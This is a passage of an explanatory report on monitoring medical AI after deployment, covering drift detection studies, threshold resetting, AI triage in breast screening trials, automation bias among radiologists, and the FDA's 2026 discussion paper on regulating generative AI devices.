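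*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with slightly different numbers, compared several values of k. Raising k from 0.10 to 0.75 increased the delay for CT slices from two days to four. None of these settings gave a false alarm, but 30 days without drift is a short test. A chart that gives a false alarm every 20 days on average would give none in 30 days about a fifth of the time.

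The experiment with children's X-rays also shows how hard it can be to interpret an alarm. The method flagged 85% of the children's images, but also 85% of adult X-rays from a Spanish hospital. It may therefore have flagged the children's images because of where they came from, rather than because of the patients' ages. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that their method can't identify the cause of a change.

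Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied a harder problem, in which each new image resembles some old ones and only the mix has changed. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from California and simulated hospitals with only one kind of patient or image. Their best method trains a neural network to tell the old images from the new ones. If the network does this better than chance on images it has not seen before, the two groups differ.

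| New images come only from | Images used for training | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs too poor to interpret | 100 | All |
| The lowest usable quality | 500 | All |
| Patients with another eye disease | 500 | All |
| Latin American patients, already the majority | 2,000 | Nearly all |
| Women | 30,000 | 79% |

Each test also used up to 500 further images from each group. The researchers accepted a 5% false alarm rate per test, so a hospital that tested weekly would get two or three false alarms a year.

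These shifts were extreme, because every new image came from the chosen group, and the method detected weaker shifts less often. Monitoring was still needed, because the sensitivity of the researchers' own model for retinopathy that needs a specialist ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups. The model was for research and not fit for clinics, but in a clinic whose patients came mainly from one group, its sensitivity could be well below the overall 66%.

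In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario to study the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, a real rather than simulated change. Their model was built to detect 14 abnormalities, and its average AUROC stayed about the same when the pandemic began. But a monitor that compared both the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the first wave, after some delay.

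The researchers also changed the mix of patients artificially, with 4,000 X-rays in each of the two sets being compared. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to set off the monitor, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65. They could not explain the difference. Detection also depended on the number of images. With 4,000 in each set, the monitor detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

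### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

The steady AUROC can be read in two ways, both incomplete. Kore and colleagues see it as evidence that hospitals should not rely on accuracy to detect drift, but a hospital could conclude that the alarm didn't matter because the model was still working. The AUROC showed that, on average, the model still ranked patients well for the 14 abnormalities it knew, but it did not measure whether doctors now needed a model that recognised a new disease. An average can also hide opposite changes. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall measures moved by less than 3%, while the results for single abnormalities varied more.

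In the retinal study, a change could improve the model's performance in one respect and worsen it in another. The model's sensitivity was 82% among patients with another eye disease, compared with 58% among the rest, but its overall accuracy was lower. A clinic with many such patients would get an alarm, and whether the change was harmful would depend on how much the clinic wanted to avoid unnecessary referrals.

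Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built changes that were certain to be harmless. The last step of their chest X-ray models turns an image's internal representation, h, into output scores, z:

z = Wh + b

W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) + b = Wh + b, so adding v to the representation h changes it without affecting any score. For example, if a model's only score is the sum of two numbers, adding 5 to the first and subtracting 5 from the second leaves the score the same.

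The researchers made six such changes across two public models. A monitor tracking the representations raised an alarm for all six, and one tracking the scores raised none. They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests, and the score monitor in 52%.

The results still give hospitals a reason to monitor more than the scores. The average change in the models' predicted probabilities best indicated whether those probabilities had become less accurate, but a representation monitor best indicated a loss of AUROC. The test was also artificial, and neither model reached the researchers' minimum AUROC of 0.75 on the X-rays they used. Still, it shows convincingly that an alarm can correctly detect a statistical change that has no medical importance.

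Even a perfect monitor of inputs and outputs would miss a pure concept shift. When doctors adopt a broader definition of sepsis, for example, the inputs stay the same, and so do a fixed model's scores.

### Working out what kind of change it is

The recall rate itself can help to rule out a change in how common a disease is. If sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, one can calculate the prevalence that would produce the new rate:

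prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a mammography AI flags 91% of women with cancer and 12% of the others, and the share of all women it flags jumps to 30%. The formula gives (0.30 − 0.12) / (0.91 − 0.12) = 0.23. For cancer alone to explain the jump, 23% of the women would need to have it, when the normal figure is under 1%. The staff can therefore quickly rule out a rise in cancer as the explanation and check the machines. The method is less decisive for a small change, or for a disease such as flu whose prevalence can change that much.

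More elaborate methods combine such estimates with a comparison of the images. Badea and colleagues cite work by Roschewitz and colleagues, who use a model's outputs and separately learned image representations to distinguish changes in prevalence, changes in the images and mixtures of the two. These methods reduce the number of possible causes but can't identify the specific one, because new software, a new machine, a badly trained technician and a different group of patients would all count as changes in the images.

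Ordinary records are often more useful for that. In Grampian, the explanation was in the file headers. Hospitals should also record the version of the AI, because companies regularly update the mammography models they sell, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. If the machine and the model change in the same week, hospitals may be unable to tell which one caused a jump.

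### Responding to an alarm

Feng and colleagues want hospitals to work with the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians to find the cause of an alarm. Staff can sensibly start with quick checks, such as for missing data and recent upgrades, and then compare machines, sites and patient groups. If the cause is still unclear, they can collect diagnoses for a sample of recent patients. The hospital's response should depend on what they find.

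| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Patients have changed, but accuracy holds | Keep using the model and update the chart's baseline |
| Scores have moved, but the ranking is still good | Reset the threshold and test it |
| The ranking has become worse | Stop relying on the model until the developer has repaired or retrained it |
| Some patients or machines are outside the operating conditions | Stop using the model for those cases |
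| Nobody can explain a large change | Suspend the model while the investigation continues |

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold so that the AI flags the same share of women as before the upgrade. Staff could do this without waiting for any diagnoses. With 1,000 new mammograms, they could bring the share to within about two percentage points of the usual 13%. But they would be assuming that cancer is as common as before and that the AI still ranks women as well as it did. The new threshold should therefore be provisional until the developer has tested it on mammograms from women known to have cancer.

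Retraining is slower because it needs recent images with reliable diagnoses, and it can introduce new errors while removing old ones. It also changes a regulated device. In the United States, a maker can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes each change, how the maker will carry it out and test it, and what could go wrong. If a change passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without a new application.

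Pre-approval through such a plan is most useful for changes that the maker knows will happen again, such as mammography software upgrades. The plan could allow the company to reset the AI's threshold for new machine software if the AI then reached an agreed sensitivity and recall rate on a fixed set of test images. A plan written in 2019 could hardly have covered COVID-19 in the same way, because nobody could have specified the tests for a disease that had no cases yet.

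Before a hospital first switches on a model, it should decide what would justify suspending it, so that staff don't have to argue about it during a crisis, as Michigan's nurses did with the sepsis alert. One clear reason is a confirmed fall in accuracy below an agreed minimum. Another is a workload that staff can't handle, whether or not the alerts are correct. If a breast clinic has room to examine 9% of screened women and the AI starts to recall 30%, women with cancer will wait behind healthy ones. The hospital should also set a time limit for explaining a large change, and stop using the model if the change is still unexplained by then.

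Switching off the AI causes little disruption where two people still read every mammogram, but if it has replaced one of them, somebody has to read thousands of extra images. A delayed diagnosis may then do more harm than a temporary rise in false alarms. The plan therefore needs to specify who takes over and what evidence would justify switching the AI back on.

### Testing again at each hospital

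The upgrade in Grampian is a strong argument for repeated local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it, at regular intervals, and after any important change. Tests elsewhere did not show that half the women would be recalled. A local test would have shown this, but results from version 1.7 images would have been out of date once the software was upgraded.

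Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that such checks are too sporadic and usually come after a problem has appeared. They cite an earlier review, which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools have a plan for surveillance after release. If that review relied on public documents, the true share may be higher.

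They propose two separate statistical tests with known error rates. One asks whether the data have changed. If they have, the other asks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount, τ:

old performance − new performance > τ

This division is sensible because it stops a hospital from treating every shift as a failure. But if the second test runs only when the first raises an alarm, it can't catch a harmful change that the first one misses. Hospitals would do better to measure accuracy on a schedule as well.

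The main objection is that small hospitals have too few cases and specialists for any of this. Even in Grampian, the visits after the upgrade included only 66 women with cancer found at screening, and the company needed 35 more cases to set a stable threshold. The Aberdeen researchers expect that many centres would struggle to gather enough data or adjust a threshold correctly. If a hospital tests its AI on ten women with cancer and it flags nine, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. That result would neither prove a fall in sensitivity nor rule out a serious one.

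Hospitals can share much of this work. The Aberdeen researchers suggest a national system that would validate breast-screening AI and provide representative images for setting thresholds. Hospitals that use the same machine and software version could combine their cases, and the first few to upgrade could find the right threshold for the rest. Koch and colleagues would give the technical work to manufacturers, who have the necessary skills and, in the EU, a legal duty to monitor their products. Manufacturers would need access to hospitals' images, which raises data protection questions.

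Shared tests would not show whether a hospital's own patients differ from everyone else's, or whether one of its machines is faulty. To look for these problems, even a small hospital can chart how many patients its AI flags, using a spreadsheet and without needing to know the patients' diagnoses. It can also upgrade one machine first and compare it with the others for a few weeks before upgrading the rest.

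## Breast screening: which cases the model passes to radiologists

A mammography AI can misread some mammograms even on suitable machines and at a suitable threshold, because a cancer may be very faint or a harmless change may look like cancer. Radiologists make mistakes too, though often on different mammograms. Screening programmes in Germany and the UK have two people read every mammogram, although most show nothing wrong and radiologists are in short supply. Programmes would therefore like software to decide the cases it classifies accurately and pass the rest to radiologists.

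### Settling the clear cases

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tests an approach called decision referral. The model gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and the programme sets two thresholds. The software reports examinations that score below the lower threshold as normal. A radiologist reads all the others without seeing the score. If the score is above the upper threshold and the radiologist finds nothing suspicious, a warning called the "safety net" appears.

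The researchers used past mammograms to set the thresholds so that 97% of cancers scored above the lower one and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one. They then simulated the results for 82,851 examinations from two German sites that had supplied no training data.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly settled as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
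| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Setting that leaves radiologists least to read | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Setting that finds most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either. This was possible because the AI made most of its mistakes in the middle of its scale. Its AUROC was 0.95 for all examinations and 0.98 for those at the two ends. At the main setting, about 3% of cancers still score so low that nobody looks at the examination, and the combination is better only because the safety net recovers more cancers than are missed this way.

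The simulation assumed that radiologists accept every warning, which real radiologists don't do. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so the results don't cover cancers that both readers missed. Vara, which develops the software, funded the study.

### Learning who is usually right

Passing a case to radiologists gains little if they are as likely as the model to get it wrong. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, therefore designed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to learn at which model scores clinicians were right more often than the model. It learns this from the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the final diagnosis for each past case. CoDoC does not change the model, so a hospital could add it to a product whose workings are secret.

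Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past cases in each of five score ranges.

| Model's score | Model right | Radiologists right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 995 | 985 | Model |
| 0.2–0.4 | 950 | 970 | Radiologists |
| 0.4–0.7 | 780 | 860 | Radiologists |
| 0.7–0.9 | 840 | 800 | Model |
| Above 0.9 | 970 | 930 | Model |

The model is more accurate at 0.2–0.4 than at 0.7–0.9, so a rule based only on its accuracy would send cases in the higher range to radiologists first. In this example that would be a mistake, because the radiologists are even less accurate than the model in that range.

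On stored mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by two-thirds. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical, because the system was not used to decide anyone's care.

A rule learned this way depends on the people whose decisions went into it. It may be wrong if a site hires new radiologists, or if the existing ones read differently once they see only the cases passed to them. Research on learned deferral has often avoided this problem by simulating the human readers, which is the usual practice according to *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026).

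### What a reading is worth

The example above counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equally bad, and treats radiologists' time as free. A programme can do better by putting a cost on each. Suppose a missed cancer costs 500 units, a radiologist's reading costs 1, the radiologist misses 20% of cancers, and false positives cost nothing. If p is the probability that a woman has cancer, the expected cost of letting the model settle her case as normal is 500p. If the model passes the case on, the programme pays for the reading and still misses a fifth of the cancers:

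1 + 0.2 × 500p = 1 + 100p

Passing the case on is better when 500p > 1 + 100p, which means p must exceed 1/400, or 0.25%. For a woman whose probability of cancer is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.5 units if the model settles the case and 1.1 if it passes the case on. At 0.5%, the expected losses are 2.5 and 1.5, so a radiologist should read the mammogram.

More generally:

threshold = cost of a reading / (cost of a missed cancer × share of cancers the radiologist finds)

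The threshold moves whenever one of these values changes.

| Change to the example | New threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| A missed cancer costs 1,000 | 0.125% |
| A reading costs 2 | 0.5% |
| The radiologist finds 43.7% of cancers | 0.46% |
| The radiologist recalls 5% of healthy women, at a cost of 5 each | 0.31% |

The 43.7% comes from the NHS test of Google's AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports it as the first reader's sensitivity over 39 months of follow-up, which includes cancers that appeared after screening. A radiologist's reading is less useful when it finds fewer of the cancers, so the threshold rises.

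This assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose its scores are half the true risk, and 10,000 women with a true risk of 0.4% score 0.2%. They fall below the 0.25% threshold, so nobody reads their mammograms and the programme misses all 40 cancers, at a cost of 20,000 units. Radiologists would have missed eight, and the total cost would have been 14,000. The right threshold for this model's scores is 0.125%. If the scores were instead double the true risk, the right threshold would be 0.5%, and keeping it at 0.25% would waste radiologists' time.

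Many products return a score that isn't a probability, so a programme has to use past cases to find out how often women with each score had cancer. Developers and researchers often set thresholds in other ways. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, describes one simulation in which the researchers chose the cut-off in advance so that about half of the examinations would need no reading. Choosing a cut-off this way doesn't settle how many missed cancers would be acceptable in exchange for the reduced workload.

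### Germany's PRAIM study

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested a form of decision referral in practice. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

Vara's software had two functions, normal triage and a safety net. Normal triage tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before opening the images. The safety net worked the same way as in the simulation.

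The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with AI or their ordinary one, so the study was not randomized. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer, and for more than half of that group only one did.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
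| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted figures show 17.6% more cancers detected with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and about the same number of recalls. The raw figures show 8% more cancers detected and 16% more recalls. The researchers adjusted the figures because some radiologists used the AI viewer to get quickly through examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left too many healthy women in the AI group. The adjustment makes sense, and the result held up in several further checks, but the main finding depends heavily on a method the researchers chose after the study had begun.

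The safety net flagged 3,959 examinations in the AI group. Its warning appeared for 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077. Of these women, 204 had cancer. It isn't yet known how many of the women whose warnings radiologists rejected had cancer. More than half of the adjusted increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and might never have done harm. Follow-up is needed to determine how much of the increase was useful.

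PRAIM also gives an idea of what radiologists achieve by reading the mammograms that the software classifies as normal. Across both groups, they recalled 3,067 women from 262,055 such examinations and found 45 cancers. That is about one cancer per 5,800 examinations, so by the earlier derivation, a single reading of each would be worthwhile only if the harm of missing a cancer outweighed the burden of 5,800 readings. At the measured average of 39 seconds per reading, two readers would together spend about 126 hours on these mammograms for each cancer found.

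This is a strong argument for leaving at least some mammograms unread, but the 45 may be an underestimate. Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning, and they may overlook a cancer when they expect a normal mammogram. Risk also varies around the average, and is higher for women just below the cut-off than for those far below it.

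Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, but would have saved only about 43% of their reading time, because they spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged examination and 67 seconds on each of the others.

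### One reader instead of two in Sweden

Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are a better measure of what screening misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports interval cancer results from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

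The AI rated each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, MASAI can't show what would happen if none did.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
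| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work. The 12% drop could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues as saying that the trial was too small to show superiority. The trial did show that the AI-supported method was not worse by more than 20%, the margin set in advance. That is a good result given how much less reading the radiologists did, and it is stronger evidence than PRAIM's because the trial assigned women to AI at random.

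A programme that copies the trial's rule should also check which version of the software it has. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top rating to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The same rule would therefore send different women to a second reader after an update.

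### Leaving mammograms unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, comes closest to testing breast screening that leaves some mammograms unread by radiologists. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports its results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, mammograms the software rated low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. This would have reduced readings by 63.6%. The cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

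ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) explains that every examination also went through standard double reading, which allowed the researchers to see what the AI strategy would have missed. ScreenPoint, which makes the software, reports 11 missed cancers with the AI strategy and 54 with standard reading. Those counts imply a gain of 43 cancers, but the detection rates imply only about 31, so the company probably counted misses differently from the trial's main results.

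Ten of the 11 had been found by only one of the two standard readers, so most were probably hard to see. ScreenPoint states that neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous reading. A clinic that left low-risk mammograms unread by radiologists today would be using the product outside its authorized use, however good the trial's results.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports two uses of the AI Mia on 10,889 women in Grampian, all of whom had ordinary double reading. In a simulation, Mia replaced the second reader when both Mia and the first reader recommended no recall. Staff also reviewed the 1,345 cases in which Mia recommended recall and the readers had not, which led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 additional cancers. The preferred combination of the two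 uses would have found 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer readings, but a person would still have read every mammogram.

### The radiologist who trusts the software

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how often radiologists follow wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

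| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The experiment probably exaggerates how often this would happen in a clinic, since 30% of the suggestions were wrong. But radiologists who see fewer mistakes may become less watchful.

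In a later experiment, nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Comparing the same scans makes this a cleaner test, but each group had only 30 readings, and the experiment covered false alarms, while the more dangerous error in screening is accepting a false "normal".

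PRAIM suggests that the timing of the advice matters. Its radiologists saw safety-net warnings only after forming their own opinion, and rejected just over half of them. They were clearly not just following the advice, though this doesn't prove that they rejected the right warnings. The normal tags are more worrying because the radiologists saw them before forming an opinion. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that these tags may exploit automation bias, but think this could reduce unnecessary recalls.

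### Attention and skill

*Augmentation or erosion?* also covers the best-known evidence that doctors may lose skill. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

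If the AI caused this, it made experienced doctors noticeably worse without it within a few months. But the researchers compared different patients at different times, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial report, still describes the evidence on whether such software improves or erodes skill as scarce.

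Decision referral might affect skill in a different way, because radiologists would no longer see the easy cases. If nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal in PRAIM, the share of mammograms read that had a cancer found by screening would have risen from 6 to 14 per 1,000. This could help, since people tend to overlook things they rarely see. But radiologists also learn from ordinary mammograms how much healthy breasts vary, and a day of only difficult images may be more tiring. If the software also settled the most suspicious cases, the remaining ones would be difficult but would not contain more cancer than usual.

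In Grampian, staff dismissed 96% of the 1,345 extra cases flagged by the model, with about 120 reviews for each cancer found. Most reviews took no more than 30 seconds. This is efficient, but people doing such routine work can start to dismiss warnings out of habit.

Radiologists can train on past mammograms with known diagnoses, including examples of the software's typical mistakes, and can spend some sessions reading without AI. This practice maintains their ability to read unaided, but the results of Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this ability alone doesn't protect people from bad advice. Awareness of automation bias, which the EU AI Act's article on human oversight emphasizes, probably doesn't either.

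Blinded first reads address the problem more directly, because the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the AI's result. PRAIM's safety net worked this way, and in Grampian staff saw Mia's result only after double reading was complete. Blinded reading takes more time, so a programme trying to save work may be tempted to show the AI's result earlier. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* proposes a more flexible rule, in which software decides for each case whether to settle it or pass it to an expert, with or without the AI's advice.

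A programme can look for cancers that the model missed by having radiologists read a random sample of the cases it settled, mixed in with their other work so that they don't know which ones are audits. Training and blinding can't reveal these cancers if nobody opens the mammograms. The sample also lets radiologists keep seeing ordinary mammograms.

Auditing a small share of the cases the model settles can reveal a large rise in missed cancers but not a small one. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, the model settles 57,000 cases, and radiologists audit 5% of them, or 2,850. At PRAIM's rate of 1.7 cancers per 10,000, they would find about one cancer every two years. If the rate were ten times as high, they would find about five a year. Checking more of the cases just below the threshold would reveal problems sooner, because missed cancers are most likely there. The programme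 should also check, for every interval cancer, whether a person had read the mammogram.

### Confident and wrong

Decision referral and CoDoC both rely on the model's score, which fails as a safeguard when the model is confidently wrong. An unfamiliar image can get a score far from the middle of the scale. The surgery model described earlier, for example, was more confident about instruments in pig operations than about the ones it had learned to recognize.

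Suppose 100 women have an unusual kind of mammogram, one of them has cancer, and the model gives each a probability of 0.05%. All 100 are far below the 0.25% threshold, so the model classifies them as normal and no radiologist reads them. Using the earlier costs, this comes to 500 units, compared with an expected 200 if a radiologist had read them. CoDoC would make the same mistake, because a low score looks the same whether the image is unusual or ordinary, and the model was nearly always right at that score in CoDoC's past cases.

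A programme therefore needs to check separately that an examination is within the model's scope before it looks at the score. In Grampian, Mia did not read 1,260 examinations, about one in ten, because they met its exclusion criteria. The women concerned still had ordinary double reading. The improvements that de Vries and colleagues report don't apply to them, so a programme estimating its savings has to include them at full cost.

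The check also has to cover the mammography machine. After the earlier upgrade to the machines, Mia's scores rose and it recalled far too many women, which staff could hardly miss. If the scores had fallen instead, cancers would have scored below the lower threshold. In a programme that leaves such mammograms unread, the mistake could have gone unnoticed until women developed symptoms. For their new study, de Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the machines. The vendor had also advised recalibrating Mia first, but the researchers lacked the time and the approvals, so they used the old thresholds. A programme in which no radiologist reads low-scoring mammograms could not safely do the same. It would have to return those mammograms to human readers until someone had retested the thresholds.

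## Generative AI: conditions of use when inputs are open-ended

Most of the devices described so far accept one fixed kind of input, such as four photographs of the retina or 40 items from a patient's record. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, and a medical device built on it may accept anything a patient or doctor types. The sepsis system COMPOSER-LLM does use a language model, but for a much narrower task than holding a conversation.

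Suppose a company builds a chatbot to explain blood pressure readings to adults, and a patient writes, "My chest feels tight, can it wait until Monday?" The request is outside the intended use and may be urgent, but it is in ordinary English, so a detector for unfamiliar text would probably miss it. A program can check a patient's age or the make of a scanner by reading one field in a file. Checking whether this request is in scope requires interpreting its meaning, which usually takes a language model too.

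A conversation can also move outside the intended use gradually. The patient may start by asking what a reading of 150 means and end by asking whether to take a second tablet. If each reply had a 0.5% chance of giving treatment advice, independently of the others, the chance of at least one lapse in 20 replies would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. Real lapses are probably not independent, but testing single questions would still miss much of the problem.

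The device maker often doesn't build the language model either. It pays for access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from another company, and adds its own instructions and safety filters. It may not know what the supplier trained the model on, in which case it can't fill in that part of a model card. The supplier can also change the model itself without the device maker doing anything. This differs from Grampian, where the AI stayed the same but new software on the X-ray machines roughly tripled its recall rate.

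Regulators have little experience with generative AI devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the FDA had authorized one. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a language model that talks to the patient while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. The two papers may define generative AI devices differently. UpDoc's design avoids much of the scope problem because the protocol can only produce decisions that somebody wrote into it.

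### Two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance, so it has even less legal weight than the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices. The FDA says the paper proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

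The paper rates each function of a device on two scales. The first is what the function does, ranging from giving information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples.

| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
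| Information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acting alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA would require more evidence toward the bottom right, whether or not the device contains a language model. Advice about chest pain is high-risk even when the software only produces text. The agency would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not turn it into mere information. Functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to notice an error (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

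This is a sensible way to sort functions, but it depends on knowing which functions the device has. The blood pressure chatbot belongs near the top left if it only explains readings, but further down and to the right if patients can get it to recommend doses, regardless of its label. The FDA therefore proposes to assess whole conversations that follow realistic paths, including ones that start with information and move on to advice.

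### Examining a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach for devices whose possible inputs can't all be listed. It resembles the way medical students are assessed. Examiners test students on a range of skills rather than on every patient they might meet, and supervisors then watch them at work. Device developers would first run large numbers of test cases outside the clinic, in up to ten areas chosen to suit the device. Five of these areas directly concern the device's operating conditions.

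| Area | What a test would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | How soon the device passes on an urgent case; false reassurance; needless alarms |
| Staying within scope | Whether tricks, emotional pressure or a long conversation lead it out of scope; refusing suitable requests |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Reliability | Whether rewording or repeating a question changes the answer |
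| Acting safely | Noticing when a tool has failed; waiting for a person before an irreversible step |

The other five areas are medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication and performance in different groups of patients.

The first two areas count both missed cases and false alarms, which matters because a device could otherwise pass without being useful. If 20 of 1,000 patients have an emergency, a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital catches all 20 but wastes the time of the other 980. A chatbot that catches 19 and sends 50 others unnecessarily is far more useful, though the missed patient could die. A developer has to report both kinds of error, and the FDA would have to decide what balance it accepts.

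Statements such as "I'm 90% sure" need to be well calibrated, just as predicted risks do. Calibration is harder to measure for a conversational device, because it may express uncertainty in words that different patients understand differently.

According to Innolitics, the FDA wants developers to test the finished device, with its instructions and filters, not just the foundation model. A good score for the foundation model would therefore be weak evidence about a chatbot built on it. The agency also warns that a model's training data may have included public test questions, in which case the model may reproduce the answers without being able to handle a new patient.

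Good test scores would not always be enough. The paper lists five ways to confirm them in more realistic conditions:

1. Run the device on records of past patients.
2. Run it alongside real care without showing anyone the output.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, sometimes a randomized one.

Testing with actors seems particularly useful for the blood pressure chatbot. Past records don't show what a frightened patient would type, because doctors wrote them, and an actor can keep pressing for a dose after the first refusal. But actors' scripts cover only what their writers anticipated, so actors can't replace observation of real users.

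### Releasing a device with less evidence

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it closely after release. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift.

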